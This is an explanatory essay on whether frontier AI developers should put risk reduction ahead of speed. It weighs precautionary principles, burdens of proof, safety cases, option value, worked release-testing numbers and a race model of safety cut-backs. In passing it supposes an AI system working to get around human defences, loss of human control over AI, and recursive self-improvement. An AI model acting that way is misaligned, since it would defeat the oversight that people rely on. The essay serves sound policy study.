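# Prioritising risk-reducing over risk-taking strategies in AI development: what the principle requires and how it could be enforced

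## What does it mean to put reducing risk ahead of taking it?

Prioritising risk-reducing over risk-taking strategies is a proposed norm for the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It applies when a company cannot tell whether it is safe to train a model, use it internally or release it to others. Under the norm, the company should take the course that lowers the chance or size of serious harm, even if it loses speed, revenue or capability, rather than hoping that a riskier one turns out well.

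The norm concerns frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. As the technology advances, an unchanged model can drop out of this category within a year. Deployment means putting a model to use. It is internal when only the company's own staff and systems use the model, limited when selected outsiders get access, and a general release when the public does.

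A risk-reducing strategy lowers the chance or size of serious harm but has drawbacks, such as more testing, limited release or delay. A risk-taking strategy accepts a poorly understood chance of serious harm for an earlier or larger gain. *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle* (Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar, 2023) uses this lack of understanding to distinguish precaution from ordinary prevention. Prevention relies on estimates of likelihood, cost and benefit, whereas precaution may call for measures against a threat that is still conjectural. The AI debate centres on catastrophic harms (mass casualties, very large economic damage, loss of human control over AI systems), and there is no record of past cases from which to estimate their frequency.

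### A finished model with inconclusive tests

Suppose a developer has finished training a frontier model and cannot settle whether it would help an untrained person make a dangerous pathogen. The model answers laboratory questions better than its predecessor did. In a small trial, volunteers with the model planned an experiment slightly better than volunteers with only a search engine, but the difference could be chance. Testers got past the safeguards twice, and engineers blocked both routes. A rival will probably launch something similar within three months. The developer has five options, some of which it can combine:

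- General release earns the most money soonest and gives the public the benefit. If the testers missed something, everyone has access to it. The company can shut off a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) once it has published them.
- Limited release, say to hospitals and security teams that the company has vetted, earns less. It shows how the model behaves in real work while few people are in a position to misuse it.
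- Internal use only keeps the model from outside misusers, unless one of them steals it. It also keeps the model from outside critics.
- More testing costs weeks or months, which is worth paying only if some possible result would change the decision.
- Holding the model back, until better safeguards exist or for good, removes most of the danger from this model along with its benefits. Those may include defences against the very harm in question.

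A developer has to name the harm it fears before it can say which option on the list reduces risk. Internal use is a cautious choice if the worry is misuse by outsiders. But if the worry is that the model will act against the staff who rely on it, or speed up work on successors that nobody has examined, the danger comes from internal use, and a limited release to outside examiners could lower the risk.

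### Three strengths of the principle

Two people can agree that a developer should put safety first and still disagree about what it should do with a particular model. Their answers depend largely on how strong a rule they have in mind.

The mildest version is a tie-breaker: between options that look equally good, choose the less risky. Suppose managers estimate the value of launching now and of launching after six more weeks of tests, subtract the harm they expect from each, and get about the same figure. The rule then favours the tests. If they judge instead that the delay would lose an important customer, there is no tie and the rule doesn't apply. It is therefore easy to accept but also easy to avoid, since the people who want to launch are often the ones making the estimates. Altman (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, promised in *Our principles* "erring on the side of caution in the face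 of uncertainty", with constraints to be loosened as evidence comes in. The promise favours caution, but without a standard of evidence it may constrain decisions little more than a tie-breaker would.

Under a burden of proof, the developer must show that a step is safe enough before taking it, and critics do not have to show that it is dangerous. Inconclusive tests therefore count against release. In the example, the developer could not release the system generally and would normally do more testing. It could still choose limited release if it showed that vetting, monitoring and the power to cut off access would keep the danger small. Developers usually do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Because the argument covers only that use, a safety case for forty hospitals can be less demanding than one for the whole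 public.

The best argument for placing the burden of proof on developers is that they hold the information. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) takes this point from Judge Weeramantry's dissent in a 1995 International Court of Justice dispute over nuclear tests and applies it to AI companies. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, government agencies in nuclear energy, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation commonly define the acceptable level of risk by weighing a technology's advantages against its harms, and companies must then demonstrate that their products meet it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes the same division of labour for frontier models and adds that states must build up the expertise to check what companies claim. If developers judged for themselves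 whether they had met the burden, it would be a formality. The paper also concedes that a safety case for a general-purpose model is hard to write, because the model's capabilities interact and new properties can emerge in each setting. If no developer could meet the burden, it would amount to a ban.

Strict priority goes further by setting a limit on risk above which no benefit counts. Below the limit, the ordinary weighing of costs and benefits applies. British safety regulation has a version of this. *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, from the national safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), cites as its forerunner the 1992 guidance on nuclear power stations, which divided risk into three regions, one of them unacceptable. Suppose the limit for the model is a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to a mass-casualty attack. If the risk is higher than that, the developer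 may not release the model, even if it would speed up the search for cancer drugs.

A limit on the probability of a catastrophe is hard to apply because that probability is hard to estimate. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a safeguard fails in fewer than one in 1,000 attempts takes about 3,000 independent attempts without a failure, and those attempts would have to resemble those of real attackers. Even then, the result is only the safeguard's failure rate. Estimating the probability of a catastrophe from it requires further assumptions about who would try to get past the safeguard and what they would do with the model's answer. If the tests were inconclusive, an honest developer could not show that it was under the limit. A strict limit therefore also needs a rule on who has to prove what, which would determine whether the developer may proceed.

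Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar grant that putting "safety over gains" is not the only rational way to face danger, since people admire heroes for doing the opposite. They build on a moral argument that precaution can become obligatory when the risk falls on others who have not agreed to it. Playing Russian roulette with one's own head may be defensible, but playing it with somebody else's is not, however unlikely the gun is to fire. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) rejects the roulette comparison for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. He likens developing it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and concludes that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. When waiting is worthwhile is a separate question, but the surgical comparison does not resolve the problem of consent, because a surgeon normally asks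 the patient before operating.

None of the three versions is a ban or a demand for zero risk, though critics of precaution often object to such a demand. Druzin and colleagues quote the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's complaint that the precautionary principle threatens to be "paralyzing" because it forbids both action and inaction. The complaint is fair against a rule that stops an activity merely because disaster is possible, whatever the consequences of stopping. It has less force against a rule that compares the available options, since holding a model back is one of them and has its own dangers. European practice is also milder than critics suggest. The European Commission (2000) wanted precautionary measures to be proportionate, to reflect the costs of acting and of not acting, and to last only while the data remain inconclusive and the risk is too high to impose on society.

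### Where the idea comes from

The norm is a common idea with no canonical source or wording. The oldest similar norms are in environmental law. In Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), states agreed that where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", they would not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to put off cost-effective measures. The principle does not settle who has to prove what.

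Stronger wordings came both before and after it. Ten years earlier, as Druzin and colleagues note, the UN General Assembly had adopted a World Charter for Nature, which said that activities should not go ahead where their possible ill effects "are not fully understood". In the Wingspread Statement of 1998, which the environmental health group SEHN publishes, scientists and campaigners put the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. Courts and officials have been wary of going that far. In a 2010 case about pulp mills on the river between Argentina and Uruguay, the International Court of Justice held that a precautionary approach does not by itself reverse the burden of proof, and the European Parliamentary Research Service (2015) reports that most experts agree. Because the precautionary principle does not automatically place the burden on AI developers, anyone who wants them to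 carry it has to argue for that on the merits.

The Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, a list of 23 that the Future of Life Institute promotes, apply the idea to AI in general terms, with one principle on risk and another on races. The Risks Principle calls for planning and mitigation "commensurate with their expected impact". For *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?*, Conn (2017) asked six researchers and philosophers about it, and two of them found it too vague. Patrick Lin, a philosopher, asked whether "commensurate" refers to the probability, the damage or the product of the two, since each would give a different weight to a tiny chance of an enormous loss. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute pointed out that the principle omits a separate claim, that developers should avoid actions with an appreciable existential risk whenever they can. The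 omitted claim is closest to the norm of putting risk reduction first, because a company could spend heavily on mitigation, in line with the Risks Principle, and still choose the riskier of two launches.

Under the Race Avoidance Principle, teams should cooperate so that none of them cuts corners on safety. The psychologist Joshua Greene told Conn (2017), in *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?*, that cutting these corners puts a private good ahead of the public good. Economists would call the added danger an externality, a harm that falls on people other than those who made the decision.

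In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI responded to the worry about races by promising to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it did. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. This risk-reducing strategy would require an unusual sacrifice, since the company would give up the lead to end the race. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, noted that the company's new statement of principles doesn't mention stepping aside. The new statement doesn't revoke the Charter, however.

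### Saunders's principles and the size of the margin

*Principles for the AGI Race* (William Saunders, 2024) gives the fullest statement of the norm for AI developers. Saunders set out its eight principles after leaving OpenAI, where he had spent three years on the teams working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. He traces the principles to a discussion of the company's draft safety policy, when a senior executive asked whether he couldn't imagine wanting to deploy a system in the "Critical" risk category, the most severe. In effect, the executive was asking whether any benefit could be large enough to justify the risk, and under strict priority none could. Saunders and others argued for a commitment not to release systems in the top two categories unless the company could first reduce the risk, and he credits OpenAI with making that commitment.

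Four of the eight principles concern races. Under them, a developer should set written conditions for stopping, find out how close its rivals really are, consider how bad it would be if they won, and seriously try the alternatives. Others concern legitimate authority, accountability and noticing when one can no longer live up to one's own rules. The second principle, which is the most relevant here, forbids actions that impose significant risks on others "without overwhelming evidence of net benefit". The developer must write a case that includes the harms to the rest of society, examine benefits as rigorously as risks, and submit the case to independent reviewers. The benefits must also exceed the harms by a wide margin in case the estimates are wrong. A factor of 1.1 is not enough, though a factor of ten may be.

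Saunders ranks the evidence for such a case on nine levels. The highest is mathematical proof, which he thinks is out of reach for AI. It is followed by precise theory, then a safety case that scientists broadly accept together with testing, then extensive testing that tries and fails to bring out dangerous abilities. The lowest level is "vibes". The evidence for the model in the example ranks well down the scale, because its testers found ways past the safeguards and its engineers blocked those without showing that they understood the cause. Saunders considers such patching unacceptable where the stakes are catastrophic, because nobody knows how many similar flaws remain.

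His position combines more than one of the three strengths. The demand for overwhelming evidence is a burden of proof. He also leans towards a limit. He says a 1 in 1,000 chance that the first atomic test would end the world would probably have been too high, though he could accept the actual test because calculations had ruled out the danger beyond reasonable doubt. For AI, he would ideally want a proof that the risk is below an acceptable level, however useful the system is. He doubts that anyone will understand these systems well enough to provide one, so he falls back on what he calls a safety-benefits analysis, which takes benefits into account.

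Readers of Saunders's post objected to the tenfold margin. One commenter called it probably "crippling" and gave a hypothetical example. A US government project expects its plans to carry an 8 percent chance of an AI takeover, while a careless Chinese project would carry a 50 percent chance if it got there first, and both estimates are sound. If the American project would prevent the Chinese one, going ahead averts about six times as much risk as it creates. Because the rule requires ten times, it would stop the safer project and let the more dangerous one proceed. The commenter acknowledged that a crippling policy could still be right.

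Saunders withdrew the tenfold margin as a rule about percentage points of existential risk. He suggested instead requiring something like a 95 percent chance that the action does more good than harm, after allowing for the decision-maker's bias. He remained suspicious of any argument of the form "the case exactly balances, so let's ship". The revised test would let the American project proceed on the numbers given, but only because the example stipulates that they are sound. In practice, the estimates would come from people with a stake in the answer. Another reader proposed replacing the numerical threshold with a test of how many people without a conflict of interest have thought hard about the decision, how varied a group they are, and how far they agree. That seems the better test for the inconclusive model too, since any ratio of benefit to harm there would be largely guesswork.

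### Training and internal use

A model can do harm before its release, the stage that most of the wordings above bring to mind. Thieves can copy the model or the methods behind it. The reader who objected to the tenfold margin gave weak protection of such secrets as an example of a harm that companies impose simply by continuing their work. A company can also use an unreleased model to build its successor. OpenAI's draft policy, as Saunders quotes it, placed a model able to do AI research entirely on its own in the Critical category, because each system might then build a more capable one in a runaway cycle known as recursive self-improvement.

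*Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"* (2025) therefore puts the safety case at the design stage, before development begins, and objects to building powerful systems first and finding out their safety properties afterwards. Nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do before it is trained, so an early safety case has to rest on forecasts and on advance decisions about which tests to run, when to run them, and which results would halt the work. In the example, a developer that had made those decisions before training would already know what to do with an inconclusive trial, and would have set the rule before it had a finished model to sell.

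## When is caution the better choice, and when is it not?

A developer gains from waiting to release a model when both the harm it fears would be irreversible and the delay may bring information that changes its decision. If mistakes are easy to correct, the developer can release the model and fix what goes wrong. If the delay brings no new information, the developer faces the same choice later and has lost the benefits of an earlier release.

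### The value of waiting

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered land that people can develop now or later but cannot restore afterwards. Suppose building on it is worth 6, and leaving it wild will turn out to be worth either 10 or nothing, with equal chances. The wild land is worth 5 on average, so a planner who compares averages builds. Now suppose that waiting a year would reveal what the wild land is worth but reduce the value of building to 5. A planner who waits keeps land worth 10 half the time and builds for 5 the other half, which averages 7.5, compared with 6 for building now. Economists call the extra value that learning gives to preservation its quasi-option value. It exists even for a planner like this one, who cares only about averages and has no dislike of risk.

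The OECD, which advises its mostly wealthy member countries on economic policy, says this value depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. It adds that the costs of a policy can also be irreversible, as when someone buys equipment with only one use. A cautious developer may likewise lose staff or customers it cannot win back, and the comparison should include those losses.

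The prospect of learning more does not always favour caution either. People who expect to know more later also expect to cope better, which makes precautions now less urgent. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) studied a good whose consumption may cause damage in the future. They found that expected scientific progress justifies earlier prevention only if people's "prudence" is more than twice their aversion to risk. For a utility function u, absolute risk aversion is −u″/u′ and reflects how much someone would pay to avoid a gamble. Prudence is −u‴/u″ and reflects how much more they save when their future becomes less certain. In the family of utility functions that economists use most, a single number γ sets the attitude to risk. At wealth w, risk aversion is γ/w and prudence is (γ + 1)/w, so the condition holds only if γ is below 1, and many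 economists assume a higher figure. Because the result concerns how much of a harmful good to consume while the science improves, it bears more on how fast to scale AI up than on a single release that nobody can recall.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applied the argument to AI. In its model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may lead to a disaster, and a sector that has switched may then be unable to switch back. For example, secondary schools might be unable to stop using chatbots even after it became clear that they harmed learning. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely. If the initial chance is 10 percent, and a disaster that is coming takes five years on average to arrive, the chance falls to about 4 percent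 after five years without one and about 1.5 percent after ten.

A sector should switch once its yearly gain exceeds its expected loss. The expected loss is the chance that the disaster strikes that year, times the chance of being unable to switch back, times the damage and lost output that would follow. The sectors with the least potential for harm therefore switch first. Under fairly weak conditions, adoption starts slowly and speeds up only when people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

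Acemoglu and Lensman also found that if the potential damage is large, a faster-improving technology generally calls for slower adoption. Damage grows with the technology's power, so a late disaster is worse when progress is fast. A short delay also loses little when growth is fast, because most of the benefits lie in the future. This counts against the common argument that AI is too promising to delay, but only where the harm would be large and hard to reverse. They caution that their conclusions depend on their assumptions, and the assumption that the information comes with time alone has turned out to matter a great deal.

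### A worked example

The same reasoning applies to a single release, using made-up numbers in, say, billions of dollars. Releasing the model is worth 10 to society, but there is a 0.5 percent chance that it is dangerous and will do harm worth 1,000. The developer can test the model first, but the delay would cut the value of release to 8. The test catches 80 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5 percent of safe ones. The developer holds back any model the test flags.

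Suppose 1,000 developers are in this position and five of them have dangerous models. If they all release immediately, society gains 10,000 and loses 5,000, a net gain of 5 per model. If they all test first, the test stops four of the five dangerous models and about 50 of the 995 safe ones. The other 946 are released and bring gains of 8 each, or about 7,570 in total. The one dangerous model among them causes 1,000 in harm, which leaves a net gain of about 6,570, or about 6.6 for each of the original 1,000 models.

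Testing is the better choice even though more than nine in ten of the models it stops are safe. A flagged model still has a 7 percent chance of being dangerous, so releasing it would bring an expected harm of 74, compared with a benefit of 8.

If the chance of harm is 0.1 percent, immediate release is better. It is worth 9, while testing first is worth only about 7.4, because testing cuts the expected harm from 1 to 0.2 but delay and false alarms reduce the value by about 2.4. With these figures, society should release at once if the chance of harm is below about 0.3 percent and test first if it is between 0.3 and 3.7 percent. Above that, the developer should hold back even a model that passes, because the test misses too many dangerous ones. A worse test or a longer wait also favours immediate release. At the original 0.5 percent, society should skip a test that catches only 40 percent of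 dangerous models, or one whose delay reduces the value by 4 instead of 2.

The firm's own calculation is different because it captures only 6 of the 10, with the rest going to its customers and others, and pays for only 10 percent of any harm. In this example it also bears the whole loss of 2 from the delay, which reduces its 6 to 4. Releasing now is therefore worth 6 − 0.5 = 5.5 to the firm. Testing first is worth about 3.7, since the firm gets 4 in about 95 percent of cases and expects to pay 0.1 for harm.

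| Who decides, and on what terms | Release now | Test first |
|---|---|---|
| Society, 0.5% chance of harm | 5.0 | 6.6 |
| Society, 0.1% chance of harm | 9.0 | 7.4 |
| Firm paying 10% of the harm, 0.5% chance | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Firm paying all of the harm, 0.5% chance | 1.0 | 2.8 |

If the firm bears a share s of the harm, releasing is worth 6 − 5s to it and testing about 3.8 − s, so it would choose the test only if s were above about 55 percent. At its actual share of 10 percent, it would test only if it put the chance of harm above about 2.9 percent, nearly ten times the level at which society would want the test. This can happen even if no one at the firm is reckless or misinformed. Gollier and Treich (2003) concluded more generally that precautionary policies are unlikely to emerge in a competitive economy. Rivalry between developers further increases what a firm loses by delaying.

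Legal liability could raise the firm's share of the harm, but it wouldn't help if the firm disagreed with the rest of society about the odds of harm. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, assume that developers are more optimistic than the rest of society and that a regulator cannot observe their beliefs. Suppose the firm in the example thinks the chance of harm is 0.1 percent. Even if it had to pay for all of the harm, it would value releasing at 5 and testing at about 3.6.

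Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose a two-stage decision. The regulator first either permits release or requires a trial with a limited number of users, and then uses the results to permit general release or withdraw the model. This works without anyone knowing the developer's private beliefs, but it relies on the regulator's estimate being better than the developer's.

### Learning that only use can bring

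Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects to Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that society learns about the danger simply by letting time pass, which he calls "lab learning". In his own analysis, people discover harm only by using AI, and wider use makes them more likely to notice it.

Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, with a 35 percent chance that it also does damage of 4 in both. Full adoption loses 0.4 on average in the first period. But it reveals whether the damage is real, so society can keep AI if it is harmless and drop it if not, which makes the second period worth 0.65 on average. Full adoption therefore gains 0.25 on average over the two periods. If society couldn't reverse it, the second period would lose another 0.4 on average, and full adoption would be a mistake.

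Gans had in mind job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, which society can notice and then limit. With a catastrophic risk, the first clear sign may be the catastrophe itself. Whether caution is better depends on how much damage a model does before its developer can respond. In the worked example, if the developer can shut the model off soon enough to limit the harm to 200, immediate release is worth 9 and testing about 7.4, as if the danger were one-fifth as likely. A company may be able to respond that quickly to some kinds of misuse, provided it has not published the weights.

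How much a developer can learn from a limited release depends on how many users it takes to reveal a problem. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that each additional user adds less information than the one before, until some number of users guarantees a result. Under one version of their formula, a quarter of that number gives a 50 percent chance of learning something. A small trial is enough to reveal a flaw that a few expert attackers would find, but an effect on elections might appear only at full scale. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 as a case of a firm limiting access in order to learn, which many people had thought implausible when the paper was first presented.

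Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning. They recommend that the regulator use the evidence so far to cap how far a firm may scale up a technology in each period, and let the firm choose freely below the cap. Their proof covers firms that know more than the regulator and are keener on the technology than society is, because they bear less of the harm or capture more of the gain. If such a firm goes slower than the cap allows, society is at least as well off as if the firm had scaled up to the cap, because a firm that is too keen wouldn't slow down without good reason. The regulator can therefore set the cap from its own information and leave the firm to act on any bad news that only the firm has.

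Koh and Sanguanmoo do not say where the cap should be, and they doubt it is time for one yet. In 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. In hindsight, Koh and Sanguanmoo think the call was premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and scaling them up has taught people a great deal.

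That is fair evidence against predictions of early disaster, but weak evidence about rare catastrophes. If each of ten releases carried a 0.5 percent chance of catastrophe, there would still be a 95 percent chance that all ten passed without one.

### The victims of delay

Sunstein argues that the precautionary principle is paralysing because caution can also harm people. A patient may die because a useful drug is still awaiting approval, so a rule against imposing serious risks would forbid delaying the drug as well as approving it. The rule would also forbid withholding an AI model that finds flaws in hospital software before attackers do.

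Defenders have answered by limiting the principle to catastrophes, and Sunstein himself has some sympathy for this version. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed one in 2006, using conditions borrowed from John Rawls. Under his version, people should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but only when they lack reliable probabilities, when the other options could end in disaster, and when they care little for gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees. The threat must also be realistic. This rule doesn't forbid everything, because a delay of a few weeks, for example, would rarely risk causing a catastrophe itself.

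Superintelligence poses a problem for the condition about gains. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that the cautious option guarantees very little, since about 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. He supposes that superintelligence could lower everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old. People alive today have about 40 years left on average, and at the lower rate they would have about 1,400. If a launch kills everyone with probability x and otherwise succeeds, it raises life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below about 97 percent. This threshold depends heavily on the assumed medical gains. If success added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33 percent.

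Bostrom then adds the option of waiting while safety research reduces the danger. A person with 40 years left has roughly a 2.5 percent chance of dying in any one year and missing the benefits. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, his formula favours waiting until the risk is down to about 19 percent, wherever it started. That takes about eight months if the risk starts at 20 percent, and a little over nine years if it starts at 50 percent. If research halves the risk every year, the formula favours waiting until it is about 3 percent. These figures treat a year of life in the distant future as equal to one now. Discounting the future makes longer waits worthwhile in this simple version.

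A 19 percent chance of killing everyone is far above the 1 in 1,000 that Saunders thought probably too high for the first atomic test. Bostrom arrives at 19 percent by counting only people already alive. He leaves future generations for later work, but notes that his 2003 paper showed very long delays can be best if their interests count and the delay lowers existential risk. He also says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Someone who gives even modest weight to people not yet born has reason to wait much longer than the formula recommends.

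The daily deaths count against a delay only if the delay postpones the cures. At Bostrom's rate, about 7 million people die in six weeks. Holding back one frontier model for six weeks would add to that toll only if medical progress depended on that model and researchers could not use it through a limited release. For most decisions about a single model, the harm from caution is closer to the 2 in the worked example than to millions of lives.

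Bostrom's practical advice is closer to the norm than his 97 percent figure suggests. In many of his scenarios, the best course is to move quickly until the capability exists, then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. He expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers have the actual system to study. He also simulates a series of tests in which a system's chance of failing each test equals its true risk. The tests expose a system that is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, but they cannot reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. On average they improve the outcome, because repeated passes allow an earlier launch and repeated failures a later one. He notes that this works only if decision-makers act on the results.

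He is less keen on pausing early. A pause before the danger is apparent may look pointless and make people unwilling to pause again. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, AI may advance suddenly when it ends, and society will have had no practice with weaker systems. An exemption for national security could move the work into military programmes with less oversight. These are possibilities, with no estimate of how likely each is, but they are good reasons to prefer a short delay for a specific test over an open-ended halt.

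### Reducing the damage instead

Some critics of restriction would put more effort into limiting the harm a dangerous model can do to society. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take this position because they see AI as a "normal" technology. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, both transformative technologies, and objects to treating it as a separate and potentially superintelligent species.

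Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the position in November in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, one developer's restraint protects people only for a while. They favour a broad set of defences that includes aligning the models, and say that resilience, now the most neglected defence, must become central.

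Resilience is society's ability to withstand and recover from an attack or accident. Against an engineered pathogen, it could include screening orders for synthetic DNA and producing vaccines faster. Against hacking, it could include fixing software flaws faster. If such measures halved the harm in the worked example from 1,000 to 500, immediate release would be worth 7.5 and testing about 7.1, so skipping the test would be the better choice. Good defences can make caution unnecessary for a particular model, and they also protect against models from developers who were never cautious.

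They take time to build, though, and a developer that releases early uses up some of that time. Kapoor and colleagues agree that slowing the pace of change can give people valuable time to shape a technology's effects. They object when people make preserving the status quo a goal, and their example is resistance to self-driving cars even though these are safer than human drivers. Little of this conflicts with a rule that delays a release for a stated reason and a limited period, but it does conflict with a rule that lets a developer or regulator extend the delay without showing what the extra time is for.

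Resilience also works best against dangers that somebody has foreseen. Vaccines and software repairs would do little against a capable AI system that was working to get around people's defences. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the 2025 essay, argues that the comparison understates how much superintelligent AI could change. How far to rely on resilience therefore depends partly on whether one fears misuse or loss of control. Relying on resilience also raises a question of fairness, because the public pays for much of the protection while the developer keeps the revenue from releasing sooner.

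### Deciding without reliable probabilities

The worked example gives opposite answers at 0.1 and 0.5 percent, and nobody can distinguish between those probabilities for a catastrophe that has never happened. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, contrasts AI with nuclear power, where the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can quantify the risk of a limited set of accidents, those that damage a reactor's core. He thinks well-grounded figures for AI that helps someone build a biological weapon may be impossible to get until clearly dangerous systems exist.

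Rough estimates can still settle some cases, because the decision in the example depends only on the average estimated probability of harm. Suppose a developer thinks there is a nine in ten chance that its model is harmless, and a one in ten chance that the evidence has misled it and the true probability of harm is 5 percent. The average is 0.5 percent, which is high enough in the example to justify testing, even though the developer believes the model is probably harmless.

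The two possible mistakes also differ in size. Testing a model that carries no risk wastes 2.4, while releasing one with a 2 percent chance of harm instead of testing it first loses about 13.5. A developer who doesn't know which kind they have should therefore lean towards testing. This is the strongest reason for making inconclusive evidence count against release, but it depends on the test being informative and the delay being short. If the delay is indefinite, the loss is no longer limited to 2.4.

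This reasoning becomes too restrictive as the stakes rise. If the harm is 1,000,000 instead of 1,000, the test is worthwhile at any probability above about 1 in 330,000, and above about 1 in 26,000 the developer should not release even a model that passes. No developer could show that its model was below those levels, so anyone who could describe a large enough disaster could block any release. Gardiner's requirement that the threat be realistic is meant to prevent this, but people will disagree about what is realistic, and some of them will have interests at stake. Gollier and Treich, in *Precautionary principle*, warn that interested parties can exploit a lack of evidence, and that the principle can serve demagogy or protectionism. For instance, an established developer could demand tests that only a company of its size can afford.

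Karnofsky proposes starting with imperfect safeguards and improving them through use. The "early release and iteration" he defends applies to risk-management practices, not to models. He rejects both waiting for mature risk management before developing AI further and leaving AI unregulated until the science matures, because either could take decades. In the meantime, he wants companies to adopt provisional commitments, such as stronger safeguards once a model passes a certain test, and to revise them as they learn. He discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic, which has made such commitments, and that he has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

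Karnofsky's proposal fits the worked example well. The developer there needs to know how many dangerous models its test catches, and it can find out only by using the test and checking the results against later evidence, not by waiting for a perfect test. But a company that can revise its own rules can also weaken them. Karnofsky suggests that critics look at how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the open questions listed there, though the number of revisions alone would not show whether the rules were getting stricter.

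## Why does competition push developers to take more risk?

A developer that stops to test can lose customers to one that doesn't. In the worked example, a firm that had to pay for all of the harm preferred to test first, because the delay only cut its revenue from 6 to 4. Suppose a rival launches during the delay and takes half of the remaining revenue. Testing is then worth about 0.9 to the firm and releasing immediately is worth 1.0, so the firm skips the test even though the model is as dangerous as before. The rival is making the same calculation, so each firm has more reason to skip testing if it expects the other to skip it.

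### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety teams can give up when they compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability, c, which is a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, however careful the losers were.

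A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e measures hostility between teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. µ measures how much ability matters compared with reducing safety. When µ is small, the teams are nearly equal, and any of them can overtake the rest by giving up a little safety.

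Two teams may know neither their own capability nor each other's. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research when they wrote, because teams knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. If both teams choose safety level s, winning is worth s on average to a team and losing is worth s(1 − e), a difference of se. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, which adds εse/µ to its expected payoff. But the team would win half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. The gain and the loss are equal when s = µ/(2e). If µ and e are both 1, each team chooses a safety level of one-half, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent.

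Cutting precautions gives neither team an advantage. Each still wins half the time, as it would if both took full precautions, but it now ends up with a working AI of its own in 25 percent of races instead of 50. The firm in the worked example took too much risk because other people bore most of the harm, whereas the teams in this race cut precautions even though they all lose the whole prize if there is a disaster.

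How much risk teams take depends on what they know about each other's capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability, x, takes more risk the weaker it is. If everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level, s, depends on its margin over the runner-up, Δ. To overtake, the runner-up would have to drop its own safety below s − Δ, which is worth doing only if s − Δ is more than the s(1 − e) it gets by letting the leader win. The leader can therefore choose a safety level as high as Δ/e without being overtaken. If e is 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70 percent chance of disaster. The general formulas follow, with safety capped at 1.

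| What each team knows | Winner's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en) if µ is below en, otherwise 0 |
| Only its own capability, x | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − µn/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] if µ is below en − e + 1, otherwise (en − e + 1)ⁿ/[(n + 1)µⁿ] |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/e | 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] if µ is below e, otherwise the same plus (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)µⁿ] |

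Putting numbers into them shows how much the conditions of the race matter:

| Teams, hostility and µ | Teams know nothing | Teams know only their own capability | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
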